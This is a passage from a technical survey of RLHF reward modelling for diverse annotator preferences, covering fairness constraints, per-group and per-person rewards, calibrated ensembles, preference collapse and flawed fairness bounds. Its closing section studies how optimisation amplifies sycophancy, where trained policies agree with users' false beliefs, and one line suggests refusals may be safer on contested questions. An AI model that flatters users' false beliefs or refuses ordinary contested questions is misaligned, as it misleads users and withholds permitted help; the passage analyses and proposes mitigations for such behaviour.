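The index is 1 if all n margins are equal. With margins of 1 and 3, it is 16/20, or 0.8. One version of the method adds the fairness measure to the training objective, and the other multiplies the objective by a power of it. (Because the log-likelihood is negative, the second version favours even margins only if the exponent is negative.)

Equal margins are an odd goal for a reward model. If 90% of annotators agree on one pair and 60% on another, the calibrated margins are 2.20 and 0.41. Moving these margins closer together makes the model underconfident about the first pair, overconfident about the second, or both.

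Ouyang and colleagues were instead worried about differences in reward levels between types of data. In a reward model trained on Anthropic's preference data, chosen and rejected answers had average rewards of −1.39 and −2.26 in the helpfulness data, compared with −4.15 and −5.23 in the harmlessness data. A rejected answer in the helpfulness data therefore tended to score higher than a chosen answer in the harmlessness data. But Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine the distance between the two datasets' averages, because they come from different prompts. The method doesn't target that distance either, since it uses only the margins between chosen and rejected answers, which average 0.87 and 1.08 and so are already similar.

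The distributions of rewards did move closer together in Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, perhaps as a side effect of how the network generalises. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same, at 78.4% and 77.5% for the two versions and 78.1% for ordinary training. The new models also chose better answers when selecting from several samples. Changes in the offsets between prompts can't explain this improvement, since the candidates all answer the same prompt. The gap in rewards also narrowed between paired sentences that differ in how stereotyped they are, but Ouyang and colleagues say that fairness in their sense isn't the same as the absence of social bias.

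*Idea*, a 2025 position paper on fairness constraints as reliability guarantees, proposes minimising the mutual information between the reward and a sensitive category. Mutual information measures how much the reward reveals about the category. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, so the target is independence, the strict form of demographic parity. The paper uses adversarial training, in which a second network is typically trained to predict the category from the reward while the reward model is trained to make this impossible. It reports nearly neutral results on two tests of stereotyping and smaller differences across 19 categories of harm.

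With Bradley-Terry rewards, a developer can equalise the averages by adding a constant to the rewards in one category, which doesn't affect how responses to the same prompt compare. Matching the whole distributions is harder and can cause errors if a safety filter uses the rewards. Suppose 60% of the responses about weapons are unacceptable, compared with 20% of those about insults. If the reward is independent of the category, a filter with a single threshold blocks the same share of both.

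## Using several reward functions instead of one

The training methods described so far adjust a single reward function, so a response gets the same score for every annotator group, even when the groups disagree about it. Developers can instead train several reward functions, from one per group to one per person. Each can then be calibrated for the people it represents, but this brings back the conflict between calibration and balance. These approaches differ in how much the developer has to know about who made each comparison, and none of them determines which reward function should apply to a given response.

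### A reward for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with a lower bound on how badly one reward serves a group. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights φ if the developer trains it on everyone's comparisons and φ_u if the developer uses only those of group u. Then

‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / 4D,

where η_u is the group's share of the comparisons, D is an upper limit on the length of a response's feature vector, and ε measures how much the group's preferences stand out. With only two groups and one pair of responses, ε is the difference between the groups' probabilities of preferring the first response.

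In the 70/30 example, ε is 0.7, so ε(1 − η_u) is 0.21 for group A and 0.49 for group B. These equal the distances between the pooled share and each group's probability, so the bound converts the pooled score's error for each group into a distance between reward parameters. With three or more groups, the bound applies only to a group that differs from some other group more than any remaining group does.

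A second theorem extends the bound to the policy. When the developer trains the policy on the pooled reward, group u loses at least a constant times ε(1 − η_u)/(β²D²), measured by its own reward minus the usual KL penalty. The loss can therefore be large when the penalty β is weak. (The proof sketch squares the distance between φ and φ_u, which suggests that ε(1 − η_u) should be squared too.) Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but the bound is close to zero for groups whose preferences differ by only a few points.

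One alternative to a single reward function begins by sorting annotators into groups. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. Each annotator joins the group whose reward model assigns the highest probability to their choices. For example, if one model assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to an annotator's three choices, and another assigns 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, the products are 0.34 and 0.13, so the annotator joins the first group. Each reward model then trains on its own group's comparisons, and the two steps repeat until the groups stop changing. The developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but nothing else about that person.

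The policy then maximises the average reward of the worst-off group,

min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In each round of training, the developer finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy towards that group's reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. They also trained single rewards on data in which one group outnumbered the other. The win rates in this table are against the original model, with GPT-4 as the judge:

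| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

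Even a two-to-one majority made the single reward worse than a coin flip for the minority. MaxMin-RLHF served both groups, but its clustering used equal numbers of users from each, so the fair comparison is with the first row, where the minority's win rate was 52%. On two other pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by only 2 to 3 points over a single reward trained on even data. The tests used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

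A more basic problem is that the max-min rule compares reward levels between groups, and comparison data don't determine those levels. In this invented example, each group has its own rewards for three replies to the same prompt:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 2.2 | −1.0 |
| Reply 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Reply 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The lower of the two rewards is −1.0 for reply 1, 0.5 for reply 2 and −0.5 for reply 3, so the rule picks reply 2. Subtracting 4 from all of A's rewards doesn't change any prediction about A's preferences, but it makes A's reward lower than B's for every reply, so the rule picks reply 1, A's favourite. A developer could avoid this by measuring how much each group gains over the reference model's replies, which would cancel the constant, but the published objective has no such baseline.

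### When one group is small

Learning a separate reward for each group also requires enough data from each group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review experiment with different minority shares of the data. MaxMin-RLHF needed a share of about 20% before the minority did roughly as well as the majority. Below that, the policy was trained to satisfy a group whose reward had been learned from too few comparisons.

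Their remedy is to let the groups share what they have in common. Group u's reward becomes

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_u.

Here φ(x, y) is the feature vector of the prompt and response. The matrix B, which the developer learns from everyone's comparisons, reduces these features to a few shared traits, and w_u contains the weight group u gives each trait. If the majority and the minority both like correct answers but only one of them likes short ones, the minority's reward function can still use the majority's data on correctness.

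When the developer learns each group's reward separately, the estimation error shrinks as 1/√N_u, where N_u is the number of comparisons from the group. Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound for shared traits that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the total number of comparisons. For a group that supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, that would make the error about ten times smaller. This seems too optimistic for very small groups, because the developer still has to estimate w_u from the group's own comparisons.

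They tested the method on film reviews and on mathematics problems. For reviews, the majority wanted concise text and the minority mostly wanted positive text. For mathematics, the majority mostly wanted brevity, while the minority mostly wanted a dialogue of guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score:

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
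|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics. Sharing helped most when the minority was tiny. In mathematics, sharing did slightly worse when the minority was 15% or 20%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own and the shared traits interfered. In both tasks, each minority shared one of the majority's goals by design, and groups with nothing in common would gain less.

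Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate how much extra data the max-min rule requires to identify the worst-off group. The amount grows roughly as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the gap between that group and the next, so halving the gap takes about 16 times as much data. They argue that the worst-off group is the one with the most spread-out ideal policy, and they measure the gap by how spread out each group's ideal policy is. That claim can't hold for all rewards, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing the group's ideal policy. They acknowledge the unknown constant and rely on the assumption of a linear reward to fix it.

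### An ensemble that matches the overall split

Some datasets record how many annotators preferred each response but not who they were. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, need only those shares. They train an ensemble of rewards, each with a weight, and count each reward as a vote for whichever response it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the weighted share of votes for a response always equals the share of annotators who prefer it. It is ε-pairwise calibrated if

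E[(p̂ − p)²] ≤ ε,

where p̂ is the ensemble's share and p is the annotators' share, averaged over pairs of responses that the base policy writes.

An ensemble of reward functions can match preferences that no single reward function can. In the preference cycle, two-thirds majorities prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Three equally weighted reward functions reproduce these splits exactly if they rank the responses, from best to worst, 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2.

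For m responses to one prompt, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rewards are always enough for a perfect ensemble, or 46 for ten responses. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding those rewards is NP-hard, even if the developer knows every split exactly. Each reward ranks all the responses, so a perfect ensemble is a mixture of rankings that produces the observed splits. A fast way to find such mixtures would also solve the classic hard problem of ordering items so that the order contradicts as few given preferences as possible.

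Approximate calibration needs few rewards. Suppose the developer picks k annotators at random and gives each one's reward a weight of 1/k. If a share p of all annotators prefer the first response in a pair, the share among those k has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some choice of k annotators must do at least as well as the average choice, so 1/(4ε) rewards, rounded up, are enough for a squared error of ε. A typical error of 10 percentage points (ε = 0.01) takes 25 rewards, and a typical error of 5 points takes 100. These numbers don't depend on how many annotators or prompts there are. However, the proof only shows that such an ensemble exists, because nobody can observe an annotator's complete reward function.

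A calibrated ensemble may still contain a reward that most people would find repellent. Halpern and colleagues give each reward a disagreement score, the chance that it contradicts a random annotator on a random pair. They call a reward an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest possible score plus (β + 1)√ε, where β is at least 2. They prove that outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and that removing them leaves an ensemble with a squared error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

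This guarantee is loose at realistic levels of accuracy. In the dataset where annotators agreed most, 84% sided with the majority on average, so even the best reward would contradict about 16% of judgements. With ε = 0.01 and β = 3, a reward would have to contradict 88% of judgements to count as an outlier. Outliers could hold half the weight, and the typical error could reach 60 points after they are removed. The pruning step may still be useful, since it only compares each reward with the rest of the ensemble and needs no new labels.

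Halpern and colleagues train an ensemble one reward at a time. They train the first on the share of annotators who prefer each response, and each later one on the remaining error. If 60% of annotators prefer the first response in a pair and the first reward also scores it higher, the ensemble's share is 100%, which is 40 points too high, so the next reward learns to score the second response higher. After each addition, the developer recalculates all the rewards' weights to fit the annotators' shares as closely as possible. Each reward requires another round of fine-tuning, and also its own policy if the ensemble is to produce different replies.

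The experiments used ensembles of eight reward functions on four datasets, starting from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Two to four rewards together had a lower error than any single reward could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six. But the single reward counted as one vote, so on a pair with a 60–40 preference split it had to predict 100% or 0%. A Bradley-Terry model could predict 60% for that pair. The result therefore shows that a few votes represent disagreement better than one vote does, which is easier than beating the probabilities of an ordinary reward model. The practical advantage of the ensemble is that its members rank responses differently, so a developer can train a distinct policy on each.

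### Why matching the split doesn't serve each group

Pairwise calibration is a property of the whole population. Many different mixtures of people can produce the same splits, so the data can't show which mixture is real.

Suppose half of a population always prefers formal replies and the other half always prefers casual ones. Annotators compare a formal and a casual reply to a medical question, and again to a legal question, and split 50–50 both times. Here are two ensembles of two equally weighted rewards:

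| | Medical question | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble 1, first reward | Formal | Formal |
| Ensemble 1, second reward | Casual | Casual |
| Ensemble 2, first reward | Formal | Casual |
| Ensemble 2, second reward | Casual | Formal |

Both ensembles are perfectly pairwise calibrated. In the first, each half of the population has a reward that matches its taste. In the second, each reward is wrong for everyone on one of the two questions. A developer could not work out which ensemble to prefer from any amount of data on the splits, but could from a record of who made each choice.

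An ensemble may have zero error overall and still contain no reward that is calibrated for a particular group. Halpern and colleagues don't claim that it will contain one. They don't use fixed groups because people with the same recorded traits often disagree and very narrow groups have too little data. They also point out that an ensemble that matches people's preferences between pairs of responses may not match their preferences in larger choices, such as which of five responses they like best.

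### A reward for each person

If a dataset records who made each comparison, the developer can go further and give every annotator a reward. Training a separate model for each would take far more data than any one person supplies. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, instead learn a few basis rewards that everyone shares. Person i's reward is a weighted average of them,

r_i(x, y) = w_i · R(x, y),

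where R(x, y) lists the basis rewards and the weights w_i are non-negative and add up to 1. Training fits the basis rewards and everyone's weights together, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For a new user, the developer keeps the basis rewards fixed and fits only the weights.

Suppose the first of two basis rewards scores response A 2 points higher than response B, and the second scores it 1 point lower. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has a reward gap of 1.4, which gives an 80% chance of preferring A. A user with the weights reversed has a gap of −0.4 and a 40% chance. If every basis reward scored A higher, the model couldn't represent a user who prefers B.

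The main worry about personal rewards is sparse data. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM with fewer than four training examples per person, and it predicted 71.0% of choices correctly, compared with 62.5% for one shared reward. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, repeated the comparison and got a different answer. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly:

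| | Shared reward (Bose) | LoRe (Bose) | Shared reward (Lee) | LoRe (Lee) | Lee's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 86.4 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Reddit summaries | 63.7 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| PRISM | 62.5 | 71.0 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 61.8 |

On PRISM, the 8.5-point advantage disappeared. Bose and colleagues built on a fixed, ready-made reward model, while Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, and it's unclear how much of the discrepancy between their results this explains. The large gains on PersonalLLM are weak evidence about real people, because its users are simulated mixtures of ten reward models, which is the structure these methods assume. On both datasets with human annotators, the best personal method beat the shared reward by about 2 points. This agrees with the blind test by Kirk and colleagues, where most of the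 improvement came from shared preferences.

Lee and colleagues' method treats a person's taste as uncertain. It turns each of the person's comparisons into an estimate with a margin of error, then combines the estimates, counting the more precise ones more heavily, to set the person's weights on the basis rewards. If the basis rewards that matter to someone disagree about a pair, the method moves the prediction towards 50% by dividing the reward gap by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of the basis gaps under that person's weights. In the example with gaps of 2 and −1, someone with equal weights has an average gap of 0.5 and a variance of 2.25, so the prediction falls from 62% to 59%.

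Compared with a shared reward, this reduced the expected calibration error on PRISM from 0.084 to 0.027. On Reddit summaries it helped in one setting and made no clear difference in the other. These figures pool everyone's predictions, so they don't show whether the rewards are calibrated for each person. There is too little data per person to check that, because if someone makes ten comparisons, the share in which they pick the first response has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

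Computation is a smaller obstacle. Fitting one user's weights took between 83 and 114 milliseconds with the older methods and 0.6 milliseconds with Lee and colleagues' method. Fitting a million users one after another would therefore take about 23 to 32 hours with the older methods and about ten minutes with the newer one.

### The argument for personalising

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should stop aggregating preferences wherever they can. An aggregated reward fails people with minority tastes, and the more traits it covers, the more people it fails on at least one. Suppose people split 60–40 on formality, length and tone, and these tastes are independent. A model that follows the majority on each trait then suits only 22% of users on all three. Gârbacea cites Arrow's theorem as a motivation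 but concedes that it doesn't transfer directly to reward models.

On this view, personalising helps users with minority tastes and does little or no harm to anyone else. That is plausible for length or tone, where a reply affects only its reader, but less so when the reply makes claims about other people or gives advice that affects them.

One objection is that personal models create echo chambers. A model that learns which opinions a user likes may keep confirming them and discourage the user from changing their mind. This worry is one of Halpern and colleagues' reasons for keeping ensembles small. Gârbacea replies that aggregation has an opposite fault, and cites research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. The proposed solution is to personalise within bounds. Style, format and technical level may vary freely,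 but value-laden topics need safeguards, such as exposure to other viewpoints and a profile that users can inspect and correct. Factual accuracy and protection from harm should be the same for everyone.

These bounds are sensible, but the hard cases are the borderline ones. People often disagree about whether a response about religion or immigration is a matter of tone or of accuracy. Gârbacea suggests treating diversity of viewpoints as a constraint during training but offers no test of whether this prevents echo chambers.

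Gârbacea calls the sparse-data objection valid but overstated, because models can learn from a few examples and ask well-chosen questions. On PRISM, however, personal rewards learned from a handful of comparisons per person have so far improved predictions only slightly or inconsistently, which supports the objection more than the reply. A developer could reasonably start by personalizing traits that show up in every conversation, such as preferred length, and leave rarer ones to a shared reward.

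### Whose reward governs a reply

When a reply goes to one known user, the natural choice is that user's own reward or their group's. The clusters in MaxMin-RLHF have no names, so a new user has to make some comparisons before the developer can assign them to one. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites earlier work finding that about ten comparisons are enough to fit a new person's weights. Until then the developer needs a default, and the obvious one is the pooled reward that these methods were supposed to replace.

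The user's reward also leaves out the people a reply describes. If a user likes jokes about old people, a well-calibrated personal reward will score such jokes highly. A developer who objects has to add a limit that applies to every user, since a more accurate personal reward would only predict the user's taste better.

A developer can use an ensemble without group labels to reply in several ways. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing the user replies from all the policies or merging them into one statement. The developer can also let the user choose a policy, or can pick one at random in proportion to its weight. Random choice preserves variety across many conversations, which suits creative writing. But it gives some users a reply from a policy they dislike, and in the 70/30 example it satisfies fewer people than always following the majority. For highly contested questions, Halpern and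 colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these.

Sometimes one reply must serve everyone, as with a public notice or a moderation decision. The developer then has to combine the groups' rewards, and different rules for combining them use different features of the rewards. In the example with three replies, suppose group A makes up 60% of the population. A weighted average gives reply 1 a score of 0.92 and reply 2 a score of 0.80, so reply 1 wins. Unlike with the max-min rule, adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change which reply wins, but changing their scale can. If B's annotators had chosen more consistently, so that all of B's rewards were twice as large, reply 2 would win by 1.00 to 0.52. Neither change affects a vote that uses only each group's ranking, but such a vote ignores how strongly people prefer one reply to another.

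Freedman uses this last approach. The policy proposes several replies, a jury of personal rewards ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Anyone can then inspect how each juror ranked the replies and how the rule combined the rankings. With a pooled reward, this step is hidden in training.

To test the idea, Freedman simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with different weights on six moral values such as care, equality and respect for authority. Juries of 30 voted on replies to three questions, under four voting rules. The four rules agreed in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when the jury mixed the centuries. On the question about gender equality, two rules most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite and the other two chose the 20th-century jury's. Freedman set the weights by hand and used only three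 questions, so the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. It does suggest that the voting rule matters most for mixed populations, which a jury is meant to represent.

The developer also has to decide who sits on the jury and when to replace them. Freedman proposes recruiting new jurors at regular intervals and dropping the oldest cohort, while keeping the basis rewards fixed. Keeping jurors for longer makes the jury larger, but their values may be out of date. If the population's values move by at most δ per interval, a jury drawn from the last ten intervals lags behind by up to 4.5δ on average, plus errors from sampling and from fitting each juror's weights. This bound covers only changes that the original basis rewards can represent. If people start to care about something that none of those rewards measures, new jurors can't vote on it until the developer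 trains a new basis.

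## What happens when a policy is trained on the reward

Users see a policy's responses, not the reward. Training on the reward changes how often the policy gives each response, so even a calibrated or fair reward can produce a policy that neglects a minority or treats groups unequally.

### The optimal policy

The KL penalty, which Lambert calls the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026, leads to a known optimum. For each prompt x, the best policy is

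π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Each response starts with its probability under the reference model, and training raises or lowers that probability according to the response's reward. Rewards are divided by β, so a small β magnifies the differences between them and makes the optimisation stronger.

In the 70/30 example, 69% of all annotators prefer the first response, so the reward gap is 0.80. Suppose the reference model writes both responses equally often. With β = 1, the policy writes the first response 69% of the time, satisfying 65% of group A and 39% of group B. With β = 0.1, the gap is effectively 8.0, so the policy writes the first response 99.97% of the time, satisfying 90% of group A and 20% of group B. The reward still predicts the pooled share correctly in both cases.

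Policies are usually optimised strongly against the reward. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At the exact optimum, these values raise the odds in the annotators' split to between the 10th and 100th power. Real training stops short of that optimum, so real policies may be less extreme.

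### Preference collapse

A policy can neglect the minority even when β is 1 and the reward is perfect. Xiao, Li and colleagues trace this to the reference model in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). If 69% of annotators prefer the first of two responses but the reference model writes it only 10% of the time, the trained policy writes it 20% of the time. If the reference model almost always writes one of the two responses, the policy will too, almost regardless of what people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

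They sampled pairs of responses from two language models and found that the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability. Length may be the reason. If one response is 20 tokens longer and each extra token has a probability of one half, the longer response is about a million times less likely. This makes collapse between two particular texts less worrying than it sounds, because an opinion can be worded in thousands of ways, and a policy may express it often without ever using a particular one.

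Xiao and colleagues then looked for a regulariser that would make the policy match the preferences in the reward, so that π(y | x) ∝ exp(r(x, y)). They solved a differential equation for it and found that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, only one works. The policy has to maximise

E[r(x, y) − ln π(y | x)].

The average of −ln π is the policy's entropy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The objective no longer includes the reference model, which removes the bias. But the reference model also kept the policy writing natural language. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model that wasn't trained on them may score them too highly. When Xiao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model this way, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the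 KL penalty.

Their practical version uses the new regulariser only where the reference model's probability exceeds a threshold, and the KL penalty elsewhere. They measured the mismatch between the policy's and the reward model's preferences over pairs of responses. With β = 1, the mismatch for Llama-2-7B fell from 2.23 to 1.57, but perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6 and responses became more than twice as long. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which is odd for a method meant to spread probability more widely. The thresholds were between 0.1 and 0.5. Whole responses almost never have probabilities that high, so the experiments presumably applied the thresholds token by token, which the theorem doesn't cover. The experiments also compared the policy with the reward model's preferences, not directly with people's.

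Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but weaken its influence. The KL penalty combines a bonus for entropy with a penalty for responses that the reference model finds unlikely, and their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives these separate weights, α and β. For two responses, the policy's odds become the reference odds to the power β/α, multiplied by the annotators' odds to the power 1/α. This table gives the probability of the first response in the 70/30 example:

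| | Reference probability 10% | Reference probability 50% | Reference probability 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 99.7% | 99.97% | 99.996% |
| Matching regulariser | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 64% | 69% | 73% |

In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1, because the quality of responses declined as α grew. They suggest noise in the data may be one reason. Annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in the Anthropic data they used, and if much of that disagreement is error, favouring the majority removes mistakes. Matching is also a poor goal for questions with a correct answer. If 20% of annotators prefer a wrong proof, a policy that matches their preferences would write it 20% of the time, which nobody wants. Xiao and colleagues therefore ask for matching only where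 the answer depends on opinion.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity, while *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the penalty as a common way to preserve diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the second view, arguing that maximising the average reward drives the policy towards a single outcome and the penalty only counteracts this. This seems right, since without any penalty even a 51–49 split would make the policy always choose the majority's response. The paper's remedy is to divide each reward by the policy's probability of the outcome, so that the policy chooses outcomes in proportion to their reward. That doesn't suit Bradley-Terry rewards, because their zero point is arbitrary. Rewards of 1 and 2 would give probabilities of 33% and 67%, but adding 5 to both would give 46%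 and 54%.

More data won't necessarily help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates the error from imperfect training from the error built into the objective. It measures concentration by the chance that two samples are identical. That chance is 57% for the annotators' 69–31 split but 99.9% for the optimal policy at β = 0.1, however many comparisons the developer collects. At β = 2, the optimal policy is instead too spread out, and would write the first response only 60% of the time.

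Concentration also makes it harder to serve groups later. Suppose a policy is trained on one weighting of several criteria, and any second weighting ranks a different response highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that when β is small enough, the policy does worse under the second weighting than choosing responses by that weighting afterwards. For the three replies with separate rewards for groups A and B, weights of 60% and 40% give combined rewards of 0.92, 0.80 and 0.30, and the third reply is B's favourite. If the reference probabilities are equal, a policy with β = 1 produces the third reply 22% of the time, so 16 samples will include it 98% of the time, and best-of-N sampling with B's reward can find it. With β = 0.1, the policy produces it 0.16% of the time, and 16 samples will include it only 2.5% of the time.

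### Bounding the policy's unfairness by the KL divergence

Choi and colleagues, who train reward models under fairness constraints, claim that the policy can't become much less fair than the reference model:

unfairness of π ≤ unfairness of π_ref + √(2 · KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference in any event's probability between two distributions to at most √(KL/2). So if the policy stays close to the reference model, no group's refusal rate, for example, can change much.

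A difference between two rates can't exceed 1, so the bound becomes vacuous once the KL divergence reaches 0.5, even if the reference model is perfectly fair. The divergence for a response is the sum over its tokens, so 200 tokens that contribute 0.0025 each are enough to reach that threshold. In the 70/30 example, the divergence is 0.07 at β = 1, where the bound allows 38 points of extra unfairness, and 0.69 at β = 0.1, where it allows more than 100 points. The bound is most likely to be vacuous when β is small, although Choi and colleagues say that it limits the damage even as β approaches zero.

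The bound can also be wrong when groups differ in size, because it uses the divergence averaged over all prompts. Suppose the reference model refuses half of the borderline requests from each group. Training changes nothing for group a, but raises the refusal rate to 95% for group b, which sends 5% of the prompts. The divergence is 0.49 for group b's prompts but only 0.025 on average. The bound therefore allows a gap of at most 22 points, but the actual gap is 45. For two groups, a correct version follows from Pinsker's inequality. It replaces the square root with √(KL / (2s(1 − s))), where s is one group's share of the prompts, and equals the published version only if the groups are the same size.

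### Whether a fairer reward gives a fairer policy

Choi and colleagues also claim that a policy trained on their constrained reward is at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small error term. Both policies must start from the same reference model, use the same β and reach the exact optimum. In their proof, they observe that a larger reward gap between two responses produces a larger gap in the policy, and then conclude that a smaller disparity between groups in the reward produces a smaller disparity in the policy.

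The conclusion doesn't follow, because the observation concerns two responses to one prompt, while a disparity compares averages over different groups' prompts. The policy also depends on β and the reference model.

The user groups whose preferences a model predicts with 90% and 70% accuracy provide a counterexample. An ordinary reward gives its higher-ranked response a probability of 0.90 in group a and 0.70 in group b. The parity constraint changes these to about 0.65 and 0.79. Choi and colleagues don't define a policy's unfairness precisely, so the following derivation uses the chance that a member of each group receives the response they prefer. In the last two rows, the reference model writes the majority's preferred response 25% of the time for group a and 90% of the time for group b. In the other rows, it writes both responses equally often.

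| Setting | Reward | Group a | Group b | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, equal reference | Ordinary | 82% | 58% | 24 |
| β = 1, equal reference | Constrained | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| β = 0.1, equal reference | Ordinary | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| β = 0.1, equal reference | Constrained | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| β = 1, unequal reference | Ordinary | 70% | 68% | 2 |
| β = 1, unequal reference | Constrained | 40% | 69% | 29 |

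With β = 1 and an equal reference, the reward's fairness carries over completely to the policy, but only by making group a worse off. With β = 0.1, the constraint has almost no effect, because both rewards rank the responses in the same order and little besides that order affects the policy under strong optimisation. The unequal reference model serves group a poorly, and training on the ordinary reward corrects this. The constraint weakens that correction, so the fairer reward produces a much less fair policy, and the theorem is false as stated.

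The main experiments by Choi and colleagues don't settle the matter either, because they don't compare policies trained on constrained and ordinary rewards.

### How a small lean towards agreement grows

Optimisation can also magnify a bias that all annotator groups share. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study responses that agree with a user's false belief. They prove that, for any measurable behaviour g, training changes its average on a prompt by exactly

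Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

where the covariance and the average are over the reference model's responses. Sycophancy therefore grows if agreeing responses have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than correcting ones.

Suppose annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one 55% of the time, so the reward gap is only 0.20, and the reference model agrees with the user 20% of the time. If responses of the same kind all have the same reward, the policy agrees 23% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 0.1. Best-of-N sampling can increase agreement more because it uses only the ranking of the rewards. With 16 samples, it picks an agreeing response whenever there is one, which is 97% of the time.

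Whether training makes a policy agree more or less often can depend on β. When optimisation is weak (high β), the average rewards of agreeing and correcting responses determine the direction of the change. When optimisation is strong (low β), rare responses with very high rewards matter more. Suppose the reference model agrees half the time and every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while 5% of correcting responses have a reward of 3 and the rest have a reward of 0. The policy agrees 58% of the time at β = 1, but less than 1% of the time at β = 0.25. A developer who tests a policy after light training could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a later version.

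Shapira and colleagues trace the lean to comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins. Agreeing responses can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. For example, if nine tenths of them win 60% of the time and the rest win 1%, they win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are negative.

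To measure how often reward models favor agreement, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question in a set of factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. Three public reward models gave agreeing responses a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling made a separate model more sycophantic as N grew, but on the other prompts it made the model less sycophantic. A version trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than its predecessor. The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so part of the reward gap may reflect style, such as a more encouraging tone. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

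Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses, just large enough to keep agreement at the reference model's level. In the 55% example, the penalty is 0.20, which cancels the lean toward agreement. They prove that, among policies that don't increase agreement, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce. The repair needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a policy trained against a flawed detector may learn to exploit its errors. They didn't test the repair, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

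### What to measure on the policy

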